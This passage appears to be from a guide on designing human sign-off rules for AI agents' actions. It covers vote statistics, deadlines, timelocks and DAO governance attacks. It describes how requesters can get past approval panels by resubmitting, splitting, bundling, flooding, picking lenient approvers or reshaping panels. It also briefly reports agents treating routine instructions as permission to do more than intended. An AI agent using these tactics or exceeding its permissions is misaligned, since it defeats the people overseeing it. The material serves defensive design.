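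Suppose the group has N members and an unknown number m of them would approve. Before any votes arrive, the model treats every value of m from 0 to N as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After a approvals and r refusals, the probability that a majority would approve is

P(majority approves) = sum, for every m above N/2, of C(m, a) × C(N − m, r) / C(N + 1, a + r + 1).

For a panel of nine with two approvals and no refusals, the chance that the leading side is the true majority is (10 + 15 + 21 + 28 + 36)/120 = 91.7%, which leaves an 8.3% chance that it is not. The next table gives the latter chance for every count in which one side leads.

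| Votes for the leading side | 0 for the other | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | | | |
| 2 | 8.3% | 26.2% | | |
| 3 | 2.4% | 10.3% | 26.2% | |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An organisation that tolerates a 2% risk can stop at 4–0. Otherwise, it has to wait until one side has five votes. No result with fewer than four votes is certain enough, so the tolerance implies a quorum of four. At a tolerance of 5% the implied quorum is three, and at 10% it is two. Bhatt and colleagues present this as a justification for quorums in general, since a quorum marks the turnout at which the votes received are good enough evidence of how the remaining people would vote.

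The risk of stopping at a given lead depends on how many people have voted. With a lead of two, the risk is 8.3% at 2–0, 10.3% at 3–1 and 8.3% again at 4–2. It is zero at 5–3, because the one remaining voter cannot overturn the result. In larger groups, the lead needed to stop collecting votes grows as votes come in, then shrinks as fewer voters remain.

The time left limits how many more answers can arrive. This matters when, for example, a panel's vote stands at 3–1 and the panel will act on whichever side is ahead at the deadline.

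| Further answers before the deadline | Chance of ending up with the minority's choice |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 10.3% |
| 3 or 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0% |

When the count is 3–1, one more answer makes it 4–1 or 3–2, so the same side still leads. Two more can at most produce a tie, which is no reason to switch. The other side could take the lead only with a third. If following the minority would cost $10,000, waiting for three more answers is worth about $400, and waiting for all five is worth about $1,030. If the panel expects only one or two more, waiting is worth nothing.

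The required lead usually falls as the deadline approaches, because fewer answers remain, but it can rise if most people answer late. In one of the paper's examples, a group of seven expects few votes until the third and last day. If the count is 3–1 on the first day, the planner should stop, because hearing from the rest would mean two more days of delay. If the count is 3–1 on the second day, the planner should wait, because the same votes are only one day away.

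### What the majority wants and what is safe

A 2% tolerance in this model is a 2% chance of mispredicting the full panel's decision, not the chance that the action is harmful. If each approver catches 13.6% of harmful requests, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, and they judge independently, the first four will all approve a harmful request in 56% of cases. Stopping there would save time, and it would usually predict the panel's decision correctly because a majority of nine such approvers would approve 99.6% of harmful requests anyway.

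The uniform prior is also a poor fit for sign-off. It treats a panel with no supporters as just as likely as one with nine, but users of Claude Code approve 97% of single permission requests. On a panel that approves nearly everything, two early refusals may come from the only two people who object, so the majority could still approve. An organisation can replace the uniform prior with one based on its own past votes. But when people seldom refuse, a refusal is stronger evidence than an approval, so the organisation should be slow to let a predicted majority override it.

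A designer can apply the same reasoning about waiting to the odds that a request is harmless. For example, approvers might be as accurate as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were when they saw the consequence stated, with three in every 40 requests harmful and each harmful action as bad as 100 wrong refusals. Two approvals and no refusals would then raise the odds that a request is harmless from about 12 to 1 to about 155 to 1, above the 100 to 1 needed to allow it. A third answer could still change the decision, because a refusal would lower the odds to about 29 to 1. On average, waiting for that answer prevents harm equal to 0.49 wrong refusals and causes 0.14 wrong refusals. The net benefit is about a third of a wrong refusal, so the panel should wait if the delay does less harm than that.

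Unlike the majority version, this version needs estimates of the approvers' error rates. The calculation also overstates the value of a third answer if approvers tend to miss the same things.

### A test on Polkadot's votes

Bhatt and colleagues tested their rule on votes from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders decide on treasury spending and software changes. The network carries out approved proposals automatically, so these votes are more like sign-off than most referendums are.

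Polkadot's existing rule can approve a proposal early but cannot reject one early. A proposal passes once the share of votes cast in its favour and its support both exceed minimums that fall over 28 days. Polkadot defines support as votes in favour plus abstentions, as a share of all the votes that could be cast. Votes against a proposal therefore don't count towards the minimum support, though they would count towards a participation quorum. At the deadline, a proposal needs only a simple majority and no minimum support, and it fails if it still hasn't passed.

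The proposed rule can do both. For large groups, Bhatt and colleagues replace the exact calculation with an approximation, which stops when

(lead² / votes cast) × N/(N − votes cast) ≥ z² × g(t).

Here z comes from the error tolerance and is 2.05 for a tolerance of 2%. The factor g(t) reflects how many votes should still arrive after time t, and falls to zero at the deadline. The researchers estimated that 159 accounts would vote on average, out of an electorate they set at 496, with most votes arriving early. At a 2% tolerance, their published estimates imply roughly these requirements:

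| Day | Smallest unanimous vote that ends voting | Lead needed with 95 votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 75 |
| 11 | 26 | 46 |
| 20 | 8 | 24 |
| 25 | 3 | 13 |

The researchers collected 1,824 proposals from June 2023 to October 2025 and kept 933 for the test. They used the earlier half to set the rule and the later half to see when it would have stopped.

| Error tolerance | Decisions that differed from the final majority | Median time saved |
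|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.6% | 22 days |
| 5% | 5.2% | 20 days |
| 2% | 1.7% | 15 days |
| 1% | 1.3% | 11.5 days |

At a tolerance of 2%, the rule decided the median proposal on day 11, after about 60% of its eventual voters had voted. The existing rule took the full 28 days for the median proposal. A 1% tolerance would have reduced the saving by 3.5 days and avoided about two changed decisions in 466.

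The 1.7% figure comes from comparing the early decision with the majority of the accounts that had voted by the deadline. But Polkadot weights votes by the tokens behind them and by how long each voter agrees to lock those tokens. The weighted outcome differed from the majority of accounts on about 17% of proposals, so switching to the new rule would have changed far more than 2% of actual outcomes. Most of those changes would have come from counting accounts instead of tokens. The test also can't show what people who never voted wanted.

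Gehrlein and Valkanova work for Parity Technologies, which builds Polkadot, so they have an interest in showing that its votes could be faster. The votes are on a public blockchain, so others can check the result. A harder problem is that people might change the timing of their votes. A minority too small to win early could hold its votes back until the required lead had fallen. One side could also rush to vote and close the question before the other had responded. Bhatt and colleagues argue that their rule still works if supporters and opponents change their timing in the same way, and they propose experiments to test whether they would.

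They also suggest opening the vote to randomly chosen groups in turn, so that the order of voting doesn't depend on people's views. This is easy to do in sign-off because the software decides whom to notify. It could send a request to five of nine approvers at random and notify the other four only if the first answers were divided or too few, so most requests would go to only five people.

If the number of approvals required falls over time, a dangerous action can pass simply because few people looked at it. An agent's request to delete a database might attract no interest, and the requirement would drop until one or two approvals were enough, even though the deletion was no safer than on the first day. In Bhatt and colleagues' model, the required lead falls because the planner must pick a side by the deadline and both mistakes are equally bad. A sign-off rule can instead default to refusal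 when there is too little evidence. Falling thresholds are therefore better kept for reversible actions, while a dangerous action should need the same number of approvals throughout the window.

### What deadlines do to the quality of review

Evidence on how deadlines affect careful reviewers comes mainly from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees in return for deadlines on its decisions about new drugs. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The deadlines shortened reviews, with the average time falling from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

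In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. They first put the rate at 14% for these drugs and 3% for others. The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

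*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up with a longer sample, estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, approvals in the tenth month became more common, which is good evidence that the deadline itself caused the peak.

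The link with safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suggest that late discussions about labels and risks are cut short. But drugs approved near a deadline may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. According to RAPS, a professional association for people who work in drug regulation, FDA officials later looked for features that predict safety problems and did not find that closeness to the deadline was one of them. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, still calls the link only potential.

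Similar rushes occur before dates that have no legal force. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Approvals in the United States rose before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, and the reverse was true in Asia. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects. The researchers found no sign that these drugs were more novel or that companies had timed their applications to get a December decision. They attribute the pattern to reviewers trying to finish pending work before a break.

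Both studies include only approved drugs, so they can't show whether deadlines also cause hasty refusals. Cohen and colleagues add that faster approval could do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious. Approving a drug takes a team months of work, while approving an agent's request may take half a minute. The research is therefore a reason to look for the same pattern in sign-off records, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be.

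The FDA's fees depended on making a target share of its decisions on time. An organisation that rates approvers only on how promptly they answer gives them a similar reason to rush, so it should also track the harmful requests they approve. It can also stagger deadlines so that they don't all fall at the same time, such as five o'clock on Friday. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting each month's approvals to twice the recent average, or holding approvals from busy periods for a second review in a quieter one. For sign-off on AI actions, the limit could be hourly, and the second review could cover dangerous actions approved in the last few minutes of a window.

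Rushed approvers can also get the terms of an approval wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that a regulator approves a drug for certain doses and uses, and may get these wrong even when it is right to approve the drug. An approver with two minutes left may correctly agree that an old table should be deleted but fail to notice that the command deletes the whole database.

### Votes that arrive at the last minute

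A late vote can decide a request before anyone has time to respond. Organisations that vote on blockchains take this seriously because one person with many tokens can change a result alone. OpenZeppelin, which publishes code for running such votes, offers a module that guarantees a minimum voting period after a proposal reaches its quorum. If the minimum is two hours and a panel reaches its quorum with a fifth approval ten minutes before the deadline, voting stays open for an hour and fifty minutes past that deadline.

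ZKsync, another blockchain network, uses this module. According to *Understanding the Voting Extension*, the extra time also lets a group of guardians examine a proposal and veto it if it is malicious. But the extension depends on when the proposal reaches its quorum. If it reached quorum days earlier, a late vote that reverses the result doesn't trigger an extension. Polkadot's rule covers that case by requiring a proposal to stay above both minimums throughout a confirmation period, so a brief lead isn't enough to pass it.

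The Arbitrum network reduces the weight of late votes in its security council elections. According to the voting platform Tally, votes count fully for the first seven days, then lose weight at a constant rate until they count for nothing on day 21. This removes the advantage of waiting, and voters can read about the candidates before voting opens.

Giving late refusals of an agent's request less weight would be a mistake, because the approver who answers last may be the one who opened the log and found the problem. There is also no need to guard against a surprise refusal if the requester can ask again. It makes more sense to count every refusal fully until the window closes, and to extend the window only when a late approval would let the action go ahead.

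### A delay between approval and action

Many sign-off systems, including AWS's, run an action as soon as it has enough approvals. This can undermine a rejection quorum. Suppose a panel of nine requires five approvals, and any three refusals block the action. Six members would approve a particular request and three would refuse it. If the system waits for all nine answers, the request always fails. If the system runs the action at the fifth approval and members answer in random order, the fifth approval arrives before the third refusal in 58% of cases, and the action goes ahead. It goes ahead even more often if people with doubts take longer to answer.

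One remedy is to run the action only when the remaining answers can't block it. Under this rule, seven approvals are always enough, because the two people left can't block the action. Waiting for those answers can take a long time if someone is away. Another remedy is a fixed delay after the fifth approval, during which refusals still count. In this example, if each remaining opponent has a 50% chance of answering during the delay, the action goes ahead in 35% of cases instead of 58%. If each has a 90% chance, it goes ahead in 8%.

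Blockchain organisations call such a delay a timelock. According to Tally's *Compound Governor*, a timelock typically lasts two days and lets people withdraw their money if they think an approved proposal is malicious. Polkadot sets a minimum delay for each type of proposal, and Polkadot Wiki's *Polkadot OpenGov Origins* notes that the proposer can choose a longer one. The ZKsync guardians can still veto a proposal during the timelock.

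A delay protects people only if someone is watching and can cancel the action. The software should tell every approver when the delay starts, what will happen when it ends and how to cancel the action. It should also recheck the facts just before the action runs, as with a held request. A delay is a poor choice where the harm grows by the minute, as with a hacked server still connected to the network.

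### Setting the window from measured response times

An organisation can choose its window by measuring how quickly its approvers answer. For each request, the software records when it notified each person and when that person answered. Requests that someone never answered must stay in the data as "no answer within the window", because leaving them out would make approvers look faster than they are.

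The result is a curve F(t), the share of notifications answered within time t. If approvers refuse a share f of harmless requests, each approves a harmless request in time with probability F(t) × (1 − f). The same kind of sum as before gives the chance that enough of them approve in time. The next table uses made-up response times for a panel of nine, where a request needs five approvals and three refusals block it. A missing answer counts as neither an approval nor a refusal, and a request without five approvals at the deadline lapses. As before, approvers catch 13.6% of harmful requests and refuse 3% of harmless ones.

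| Window | Approvers who answer in time | Harmless requests allowed | Harmful requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 46% | 34% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 93% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 85% | 99% | 89% |
| 24 hours | 95% | 99.8% | 90% |

If the organisation wants at least 95% of harmless requests to go ahead, four hours is slightly too short and eight hours is enough. Extending the window to 24 hours would let only one more harmless request in a hundred go ahead. A request that has its five approvals after an hour can go ahead then, so only requests that are still undecided wait the full eight hours.

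The last column shows that when panels click through prompts, a longer window mostly gives harmful requests time to collect five approvals. At the 75.8% catch rate from Hossain and colleagues' best display, fewer than 1% of harmful requests would pass with any window in the table. An organisation should therefore improve its prompts before it lengthens its window.

With only a few dozen past requests, the measured curve will be uneven, and a simple formula can smooth it. Bhatt and colleagues describe the share of eventual votes that have arrived after a fraction x of the window as

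F(x) = (e^(bx) − 1)/(e^b − 1).

A negative b means that most people vote early. On Polkadot b was typically about −3, which puts roughly 82% of the votes in the first half of the period. The formula covers only the people who answer before the deadline, so the organisation has to multiply the result by the share who answer at all. The formula also doesn't show how many more people would answer if the window were longer, so the organisation has to try a longer window for a while to find out.

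Response times for refusals should be measured separately, because refusals may take longer than approvals. If nine in ten refusals arrive within three hours, three hours is a reasonable delay between the fifth approval and a dangerous action. Refusals are rare, so it may take months to collect enough of them, and until then the delay should be fairly long.

Response times also depend on when the agent asks. An eight-hour deadline covers a working day if the request arrives at nine on Monday morning, but it may pass before anyone sees a request sent on Friday evening. The simplest fix is to count only the hours when approvers are on duty, and to send urgent requests at other times to whoever is on call.

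## How sign-off rules are exploited

Requesters exploit sign-off rules to get an action through, approvers use them to save effort or trade favours, and rule-writers use them to control who sits on the panel. None of this requires bad intent. Software that retries after every failure will resubmit a refused request without anyone planning it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than people intended.

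### Asking again after a refusal

If a panel wrongly passes a harmful request with probability p, and each attempt gets an independent answer, at least one of m attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If a request needs approval from all five members of a panel, and each member has the same catch rate as Anthropic's testers, the panel will wrongly approve a harmful request 48% of the time. At least one of three attempts will then succeed about 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³). The table also includes two panels of five people who are as accurate as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were with the best display.

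| Attempts | Five testers, all must approve | Five volunteers, three must approve | Five volunteers, four must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 86% | 26% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 63% | 13% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% |

If a requester can try fifty times, even the best of these panels has a one-in-two chance of approving a harmful request at least once. These figures are the worst case, because people who see the same request twice will usually give the same answer. Repeated attempts therefore help a requester most when each one goes to different approvers.

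A cooling-off period is a minimum wait before someone can resubmit a refused request. It limits how often a requester can try but doesn't make any one attempt less likely to succeed. With a fixed one-day wait, a patient requester still gets three attempts in three days. If the wait starts at one day and doubles after each refusal, the tenth attempt comes 511 days after the first.

Counting the earlier refusals helps more. Suppose four of five testers approve a request and one refuses, and five similar testers then all approve it. With the weights derived earlier, the nine approvals together add 1.04 and the refusal subtracts 1.51. The total is negative, so the request is more likely to be harmful than it seemed before anybody voted. A rule that counts only the second panel's votes would still allow the action. The software should add up the votes from every attempt and show approvers the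 earlier reasons for refusing, but only after their first answer, so that they judge independently.

A requester who has fixed the problem behind a refusal should get a new review. If reviewers refused to let an agent delete a database because it had no backup, and a backup now exists, the old refusals no longer apply. Someone other than the requester should decide whether the problem has been fixed.

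### Compound's third vote

Holders of the COMP token control the rules and treasury of Compound, a lending service. In 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large holder known as Humpy, asked three times for treasury money to put into the group's own investment product, as Haig describes in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*. Voters rejected the first proposal in May, with 88% of nearly 807,000 votes against, and the second in July, with 83% against. Within days the group submitted a third, Proposal 289, requesting 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million and more than five times the original request.

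Voting on the Compound Finance proposal ran from a Thursday night to a Sunday. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Only 57 addresses took part, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that votes in favour rose sharply shortly before the deadline, which gave opponents little time to respond.

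Opponents had cast about 710,000 votes against the first proposal, and the same number would have defeated the third by roughly 28,000. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned that the timing would put the vote on a weekend, when fewer people were watching. That may explain the drop in opposing votes, but opponents may also have tired of voting on the same idea. Lower turnout was only part of the reason the third proposal passed, because votes in favour had grown about sevenfold since May as the group acquired more tokens.

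Humpy denied the accusation of theft and said the arrangement limited what the group could do with the money. The trading firm Wintermute had already objected that the Golden Boys alone would control withdrawals.

Compound kept its money because approved proposals wait two days before they run, as *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* explains. During that wait, the two sides reached a truce and Compound cancelled the transfer. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reports that, in exchange, Compound offered a scheme that would pay people who lock up their COMP 30% of the reserves Compound adds each year. The scheme still needed a separate vote. But if winning a disputed vote earns a concession even when the action never runs, requesters have a reason to keep trying.

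### Splitting, bundling and flooding

Requesters can avoid a rule that requires approval only above a certain size by splitting an action into smaller ones. If a company requires two approvals for payments above $10,000, someone can move $90,000 without any approval by making ten payments of $9,000. Splitting also works against a rule like Pan and Hou's, which treats an action as riskier when it affects more than ten items, unless the software counts successive batches together.

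The remedy is a cumulative limit. Let x be the new payment and S the total that the same requester has sent without approval in the past 30 days. The payment needs approval if

S + x > $10,000.

In the example, the first payment goes through and the second needs approval. The 30-day window should roll forward daily, because a total that resets each month allows $9,000 on 31 March and another $9,000 on 1 April without approval. The total should also cover every agent that a team runs; otherwise a team with five agents has five allowances. These rules also create more approvals for honest requesters. A team that makes forty payments of $500 a month needs approval for the last twenty.

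Requesters can also hide a harmful step inside a large request that looks useful. BonkDAO, which manages a treasury for the cryptocurrency BONK, lost about $20 million this way in July 2026. The proposal was presented as a plan to rebuild the organisation, but it included an instruction to send 4.4 trillion tokens to a wallet that its submitter controlled. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) recommends that software scan proposals on submission and warn voters about any transfer from the treasury. Sign-off software can likewise flag the irreversible steps in a plan and require separate approval for each. QuillAudits sells reviews of such voting systems, but this advice costs little to follow.

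Flooding approvers with requests works by using up their attention. If two people must both approve, and each catches harmful requests at the rate Anthropic's testers did, a harmful request has a 31% chance of being refused when it comes first and a 10% chance when it follows fifty routine ones. The security firm Neodyme describes an organisation that received a run of spam proposals in 2023 before a harmful one passed unopposed.

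A daily cap on each requester's requests keeps approvers alert and stops one requester from delaying everyone else. Requests above the cap should wait in that requester's own queue, and the review period for each should start only when it reaches an approver. Otherwise, where silence counts as approval, the requests would pass because nobody had time to open them.

Organisations that vote with tokens limit requests by requiring a minimum number of tokens behind each one. According to Compound's documentation, creating a proposal takes the backing of 25,000 COMP, worth about $1.2 million at the time of Proposal 289. BonkDAO required 100 million BONK, which cost about $500 at the price the attacker paid. Neither requirement stopped a determined requester. Because an agent can make requests with almost no effort, a cap on their number is the more practical limit for sign-off.

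### Choosing who answers, and when

A requester who can choose the approvers will tend to choose the ones who say yes. Suppose a request needs two approvals, and 5 of the 20 eligible approvers approve almost everything. The requester can pick two of these five every time. If the software instead draws two approvers at random, the chance that both are among the five is (5 × 4)/(20 × 19), or 5.3%. But if each refusal leads to a new draw, the chance of drawing such a pair at least once in ten attempts is 42%. A refused request should therefore go back to the people who refused it.

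Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, recommends random samples because someone who is one of only three voters knows that their answer matters and is unlikely to skip the vote. But small samples can give the wrong result. If 60% of a population prefers one option, a majority of three randomly chosen voters picks the less popular option 35% of the time. With nine voters, the figure is still 27%. Meir suggests a second round when the first is nearly tied.

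When approvers are chosen at random, the choice should be limited to people who can judge that kind of action. Otherwise, a database request may go to someone who knows nothing about databases. This limit makes random choice less protective, because if only three people are qualified, the requester can guess who will answer.

Requesters gain most from asking at a quiet time when the rule needs fewer approvals if fewer people answer. If a request needs only a majority of the votes cast, with no minimum number of votes, one friendly approver awake at three in the morning can be enough to pass it before a short window closes. If the rule requires five approvals and treats silence as refusal, the requester gains nothing from asking at night. Counting only working hours towards the window also gives people who would refuse time to vote.

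Attackers can exploit a sign-off rule when the people meant to vote have stopped paying attention. In November 2023, someone tried to take over what remained of the treasury of Indexed Finance, an investment service whose developers had moved on and which had not held a vote since mid-2022. Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO* reports that the attempt narrowly failed, hours after a former contributor warned 30,000 followers on social media. The contributor had heard about it from someone who had first tried to blackmail the attacker. A company can't rely on that kind of luck, so if an agent still has permission to make dangerous requests after its approvers have changed jobs, the company should suspend the permission until it has named new approvers.

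### When votes cost less than the prize

BonkDAO used an approval quorum, the type that the theory and experiments generally favour over a participation quorum, but set it far too low. According to Halborn's *Explained* (2026), a proposal needed votes in favour from about 1% of all tokens. The attacker acquired slightly more than that for about $4.4 million. After six days, the count was 882 billion tokens in favour and 0.7 billion against. The software made the transfer in the same transaction that closed the vote. QuillAudits puts the loss at $21.2 million, while BonkDAO estimated it at $20 million, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026).

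The proposal took five times as many tokens from the treasury as the quorum required, so the attack was profitable at any token price. QuillAudits concludes that a quorum should cost more to buy than the treasury it protects is worth, which here would have meant a quorum above 5% of all tokens. But Hypernative (2026), another security firm, notes that the attacker withdrew the voting tokens after the vote and so recovered most of the money. A higher quorum would have forced the attacker to tie up more money, but not necessarily to lose more.

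A delay or a second approval for transfers would have been safer if someone was paying attention. In March 2026, an attacker used tokens worth about $1,800 to seek control of part of the lending service Moonwell. The attacker's proposal quickly reached quorum, but later votes were mostly against it, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*. DL News put the opposition at 68% a day before voting closed, with more than $1 million of users' money at risk. Moonwell also had an emergency group that could take control away from the attacker whatever the result.

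There is some evidence that such groups help. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* examines ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, and in each of these a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. Among the five that succeeded, the paper mentions a veto holder only at Yuan Finance, where the veto was not used. If the other four organisations had no such safeguard, attacks failed in five of the six organisations with one and in none of the four without. Chance alone would produce a split that favourable about once in 42 times. However, ten known cases are a small sample, and the organisations surely differed in other ways.

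A veto holder can also abuse the power, for instance by blocking proposals that are merely unwelcome. After the dispute over Proposal 289, Compound gave a group of trusted members the power to cancel malicious proposals, and Tally notes that token holders must renew this power periodically. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended it to February 2030. ENS, which runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, set a shorter limit, and anyone can revoke its council's veto after two years, as explained by alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council*.

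Sign-off differs from token voting because approvers get their votes from an employer, so a requester can't buy them on a market. The nearest equivalent to buying votes is taking control of the approvers' accounts. An agent should have no access to those accounts, and approvers should confirm their identity again before they approve a dangerous action.

### Approvers who don't read, or who trade favours

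An approver who approves without reading saves time and loses nothing if nobody checks. If a panel requires four approvals from five people, each as accurate as the volunteers, it wrongly passes 1.4% of harmful requests. If two of the five start approving everything, the figure rises to 14.7%, because only two of the other three have to make a mistake.

Response times can reveal approvers who don't read requests. The volunteers took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request with its consequence stated, so an approver who usually answers in three seconds is probably not reading. The remedies are to send fewer requests and to give each approver feedback on the harmful requests they approved. A minimum reading time is a weaker remedy, because people can wait without reading.

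Some people are named as approvers but take no active part. Humpy named five people, including himself, as members of the group that would control the wallet for Compound's money. According to The Block, one of them wrote on X that they had joined long ago and did not know about the vote. An organisation should ask its approvers every few months to confirm that they still have the role, and replace those who don't reply.

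Approvers who also make requests can trade approvals. Suppose ten team leaders approve one another's requests, each request needs two approvals, and nobody can approve their own. Three leaders who agree to approve everything for one another can then get any of their own requests through. If the software instead picks the two approvers at random from the other nine leaders, a requester gets both partners only once in 36 requests on average. The sign of such trading is a group whose members refuse other people's requests but never each other's.

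Hiding individual answers from requesters makes deals over how approvers answer harder to enforce, since nobody can check whether a partner kept a promise. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* lists bribery and vote buying among the problems that no voting design can eliminate. Unlike an anonymous network, an employer can investigate named approvers and remove them.

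### Shrinking, filling and emptying a panel

Whoever controls a panel's membership can alter its decisions without changing the approval threshold. Suppose a request needs approval from more than half of a nine-member panel, and four members support it while five oppose it. If a manager removes two opponents, the four supporters are a majority of the remaining seven and the request passes. A fixed threshold of five approvals would prevent this, because the request would still have only four supporters.

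Adding voters to a panel can also tilt its decisions. In August 2024, weeks after Proposal 289 passed, Compound allocated 300,000 COMP of voting power from its treasury to selected delegates, about six times the proposal's winning margin. In DL News' *Compound DAO rejects proposal to recall $13m voting power from special delegates* (2025), one delegate called the allocation a "bulwark" against capture. Critics said it gave political power to insiders who had not paid for it. In 2025, almost 70% of votes went against a proposal to take the tokens back, and delegates who had benefited from the allocation were among those voting.

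The extra votes would have defeated Proposal 289, but the same method would let any leadership entrench itself. Members should not vote on their own seats or voting power. Changes to a panel should take effect after a delay and should not apply to open requests, so that nobody can change the panel to win a particular decision.

When a rule requires a fixed number of votes, vacancies can make a decision impossible. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four votes to act. No party can hold more than three seats, as WBHM's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members* explains, so neither party can act alone. In spring 2025 the commission lost its quorum after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat. Another Republican left that autumn, leaving two Democrats.

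Without four members, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) can't hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, according to Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service. When a political group sued over the commission's alleged delay in acting on a complaint, the commission responded with a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year time limit. The vacancies help the people under investigation in those cases, whether or not anyone intended that.

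The president had nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, and the Senate was due to vote on them on the evening of 7 December, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). Their confirmation would bring the commission back to four members. But the commission often deadlocked even when it was full, and with four members and a threshold of four, each member would have a veto. One more departure would again leave it without a quorum.

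Basing the threshold on filled seats would have kept the FEC working, but it would have let one party's two members decide alone. It would also reward whoever removed the other members. Named alternates avoid both problems. If each of nine approvers is unavailable 20% of the time, fewer than five are available for about 2% of requests. If each has an alternate who is equally likely to be away, fewer than five seats are covered for only about one request in 90,000. This assumes that absences are unrelated, so it doesn't cover a mass resignation. Alternates also don't help if the person who can remove approvers chooses the alternates too.

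An empty panel is most dangerous under tacit approval, because every request then goes through. Software should suspend tacit approval as soon as a panel has too few members to refuse a request.

Members can also deny a panel its quorum themselves by staying away together, a large-scale form of strategic abstention. The Texas House has 150 members and needs 100 present to do business. In August 2025, more than 50 Democrats left the state to block a new map of congressional districts that favoured Republicans. The first special session ended without a vote. The governor immediately called another, and the House passed the map on 20 August, two days after enough Democrats returned to restore the quorum.

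The walkout delayed the map by about two weeks. The absent members faced fines and the threat of arrest, while the governor could easily call another session. Approvers who block a request by staying away will probably lose too if the requester can resubmit it indefinitely. A refusal that carries over to the next attempt protects them better.

### Signs and remedies

Waiting periods and delays slow the work most. Caps, cumulative limits and separate approvals slow only some requests. Random assignment and alternates add almost no time once the software supports them. An organisation can use the quick remedies for every request and keep the slow ones for irreversible actions.

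| Rule | Exploitation it invites | Visible sign | Remedy | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited repeat requests | Resubmission | The same action returns after a refusal | Lengthening waits; refusals that carry over | High for refused requests |
| Approval only above a set size | Splitting | Many requests just below the limit | Cumulative limit over a rolling period | Moderate for frequent small requests |
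| One approval for a whole plan | Hiding a harmful step | An irreversible step in a long request | Separate approval for that step | Moderate |
| No cap on requests | Flooding | A sudden rise from one requester | Daily cap and a separate queue | Moderate for busy requesters |
| Requester chooses approvers | Picking lenient people | The same few names on most approvals | Random assignment among qualified people | Low |
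| Majority of votes cast, with no minimum | Asking at quiet times | Approvals cluster at night or on weekends | Fixed number of approvals; window in working hours | High outside working hours |
| Low approval quorum | Acquiring enough votes to win alone | One bloc casts nearly all the votes | Higher quorum; veto and delay before action | High |
| Approvers rated on promptness | Approving unread | Answers within a few seconds | Fewer requests; individual feedback | Low |
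| Requesters approve one another | Trading approvals | A group that never refuses its own members | Random assignment; answers hidden from requesters | Low |
| Threshold based on filled seats | Removing opponents | Membership changes before a disputed request | Fixed threshold; delayed changes | Low for requests |
| Fixed threshold without alternates | Emptying the panel | Requests lapse because seats are vacant | Alternates named in advance | Low |
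| Participation quorum | Walkouts | Absences cluster on disputed requests | Minimum number of approvals instead | Low |

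## Testing a rule before and after it is adopted

Suppose a hospital group lets an AI agent do its purchasing. The agent makes 400 requests a day, and the group expects four of them to be harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster's account or an order for the wrong strength of a drug. Five approvers can each review about 20 requests a day.

### A complete design

The hospital sorts the requests by whether anyone can undo them, and gives each class its own rule.

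| | Routine orders | Changed orders | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical request | Repeat order at the contract price | New product, substitute or price rise | New payee, changed bank details or non-refundable deposit |
| Requests a day | 340 | 50 | 10 |
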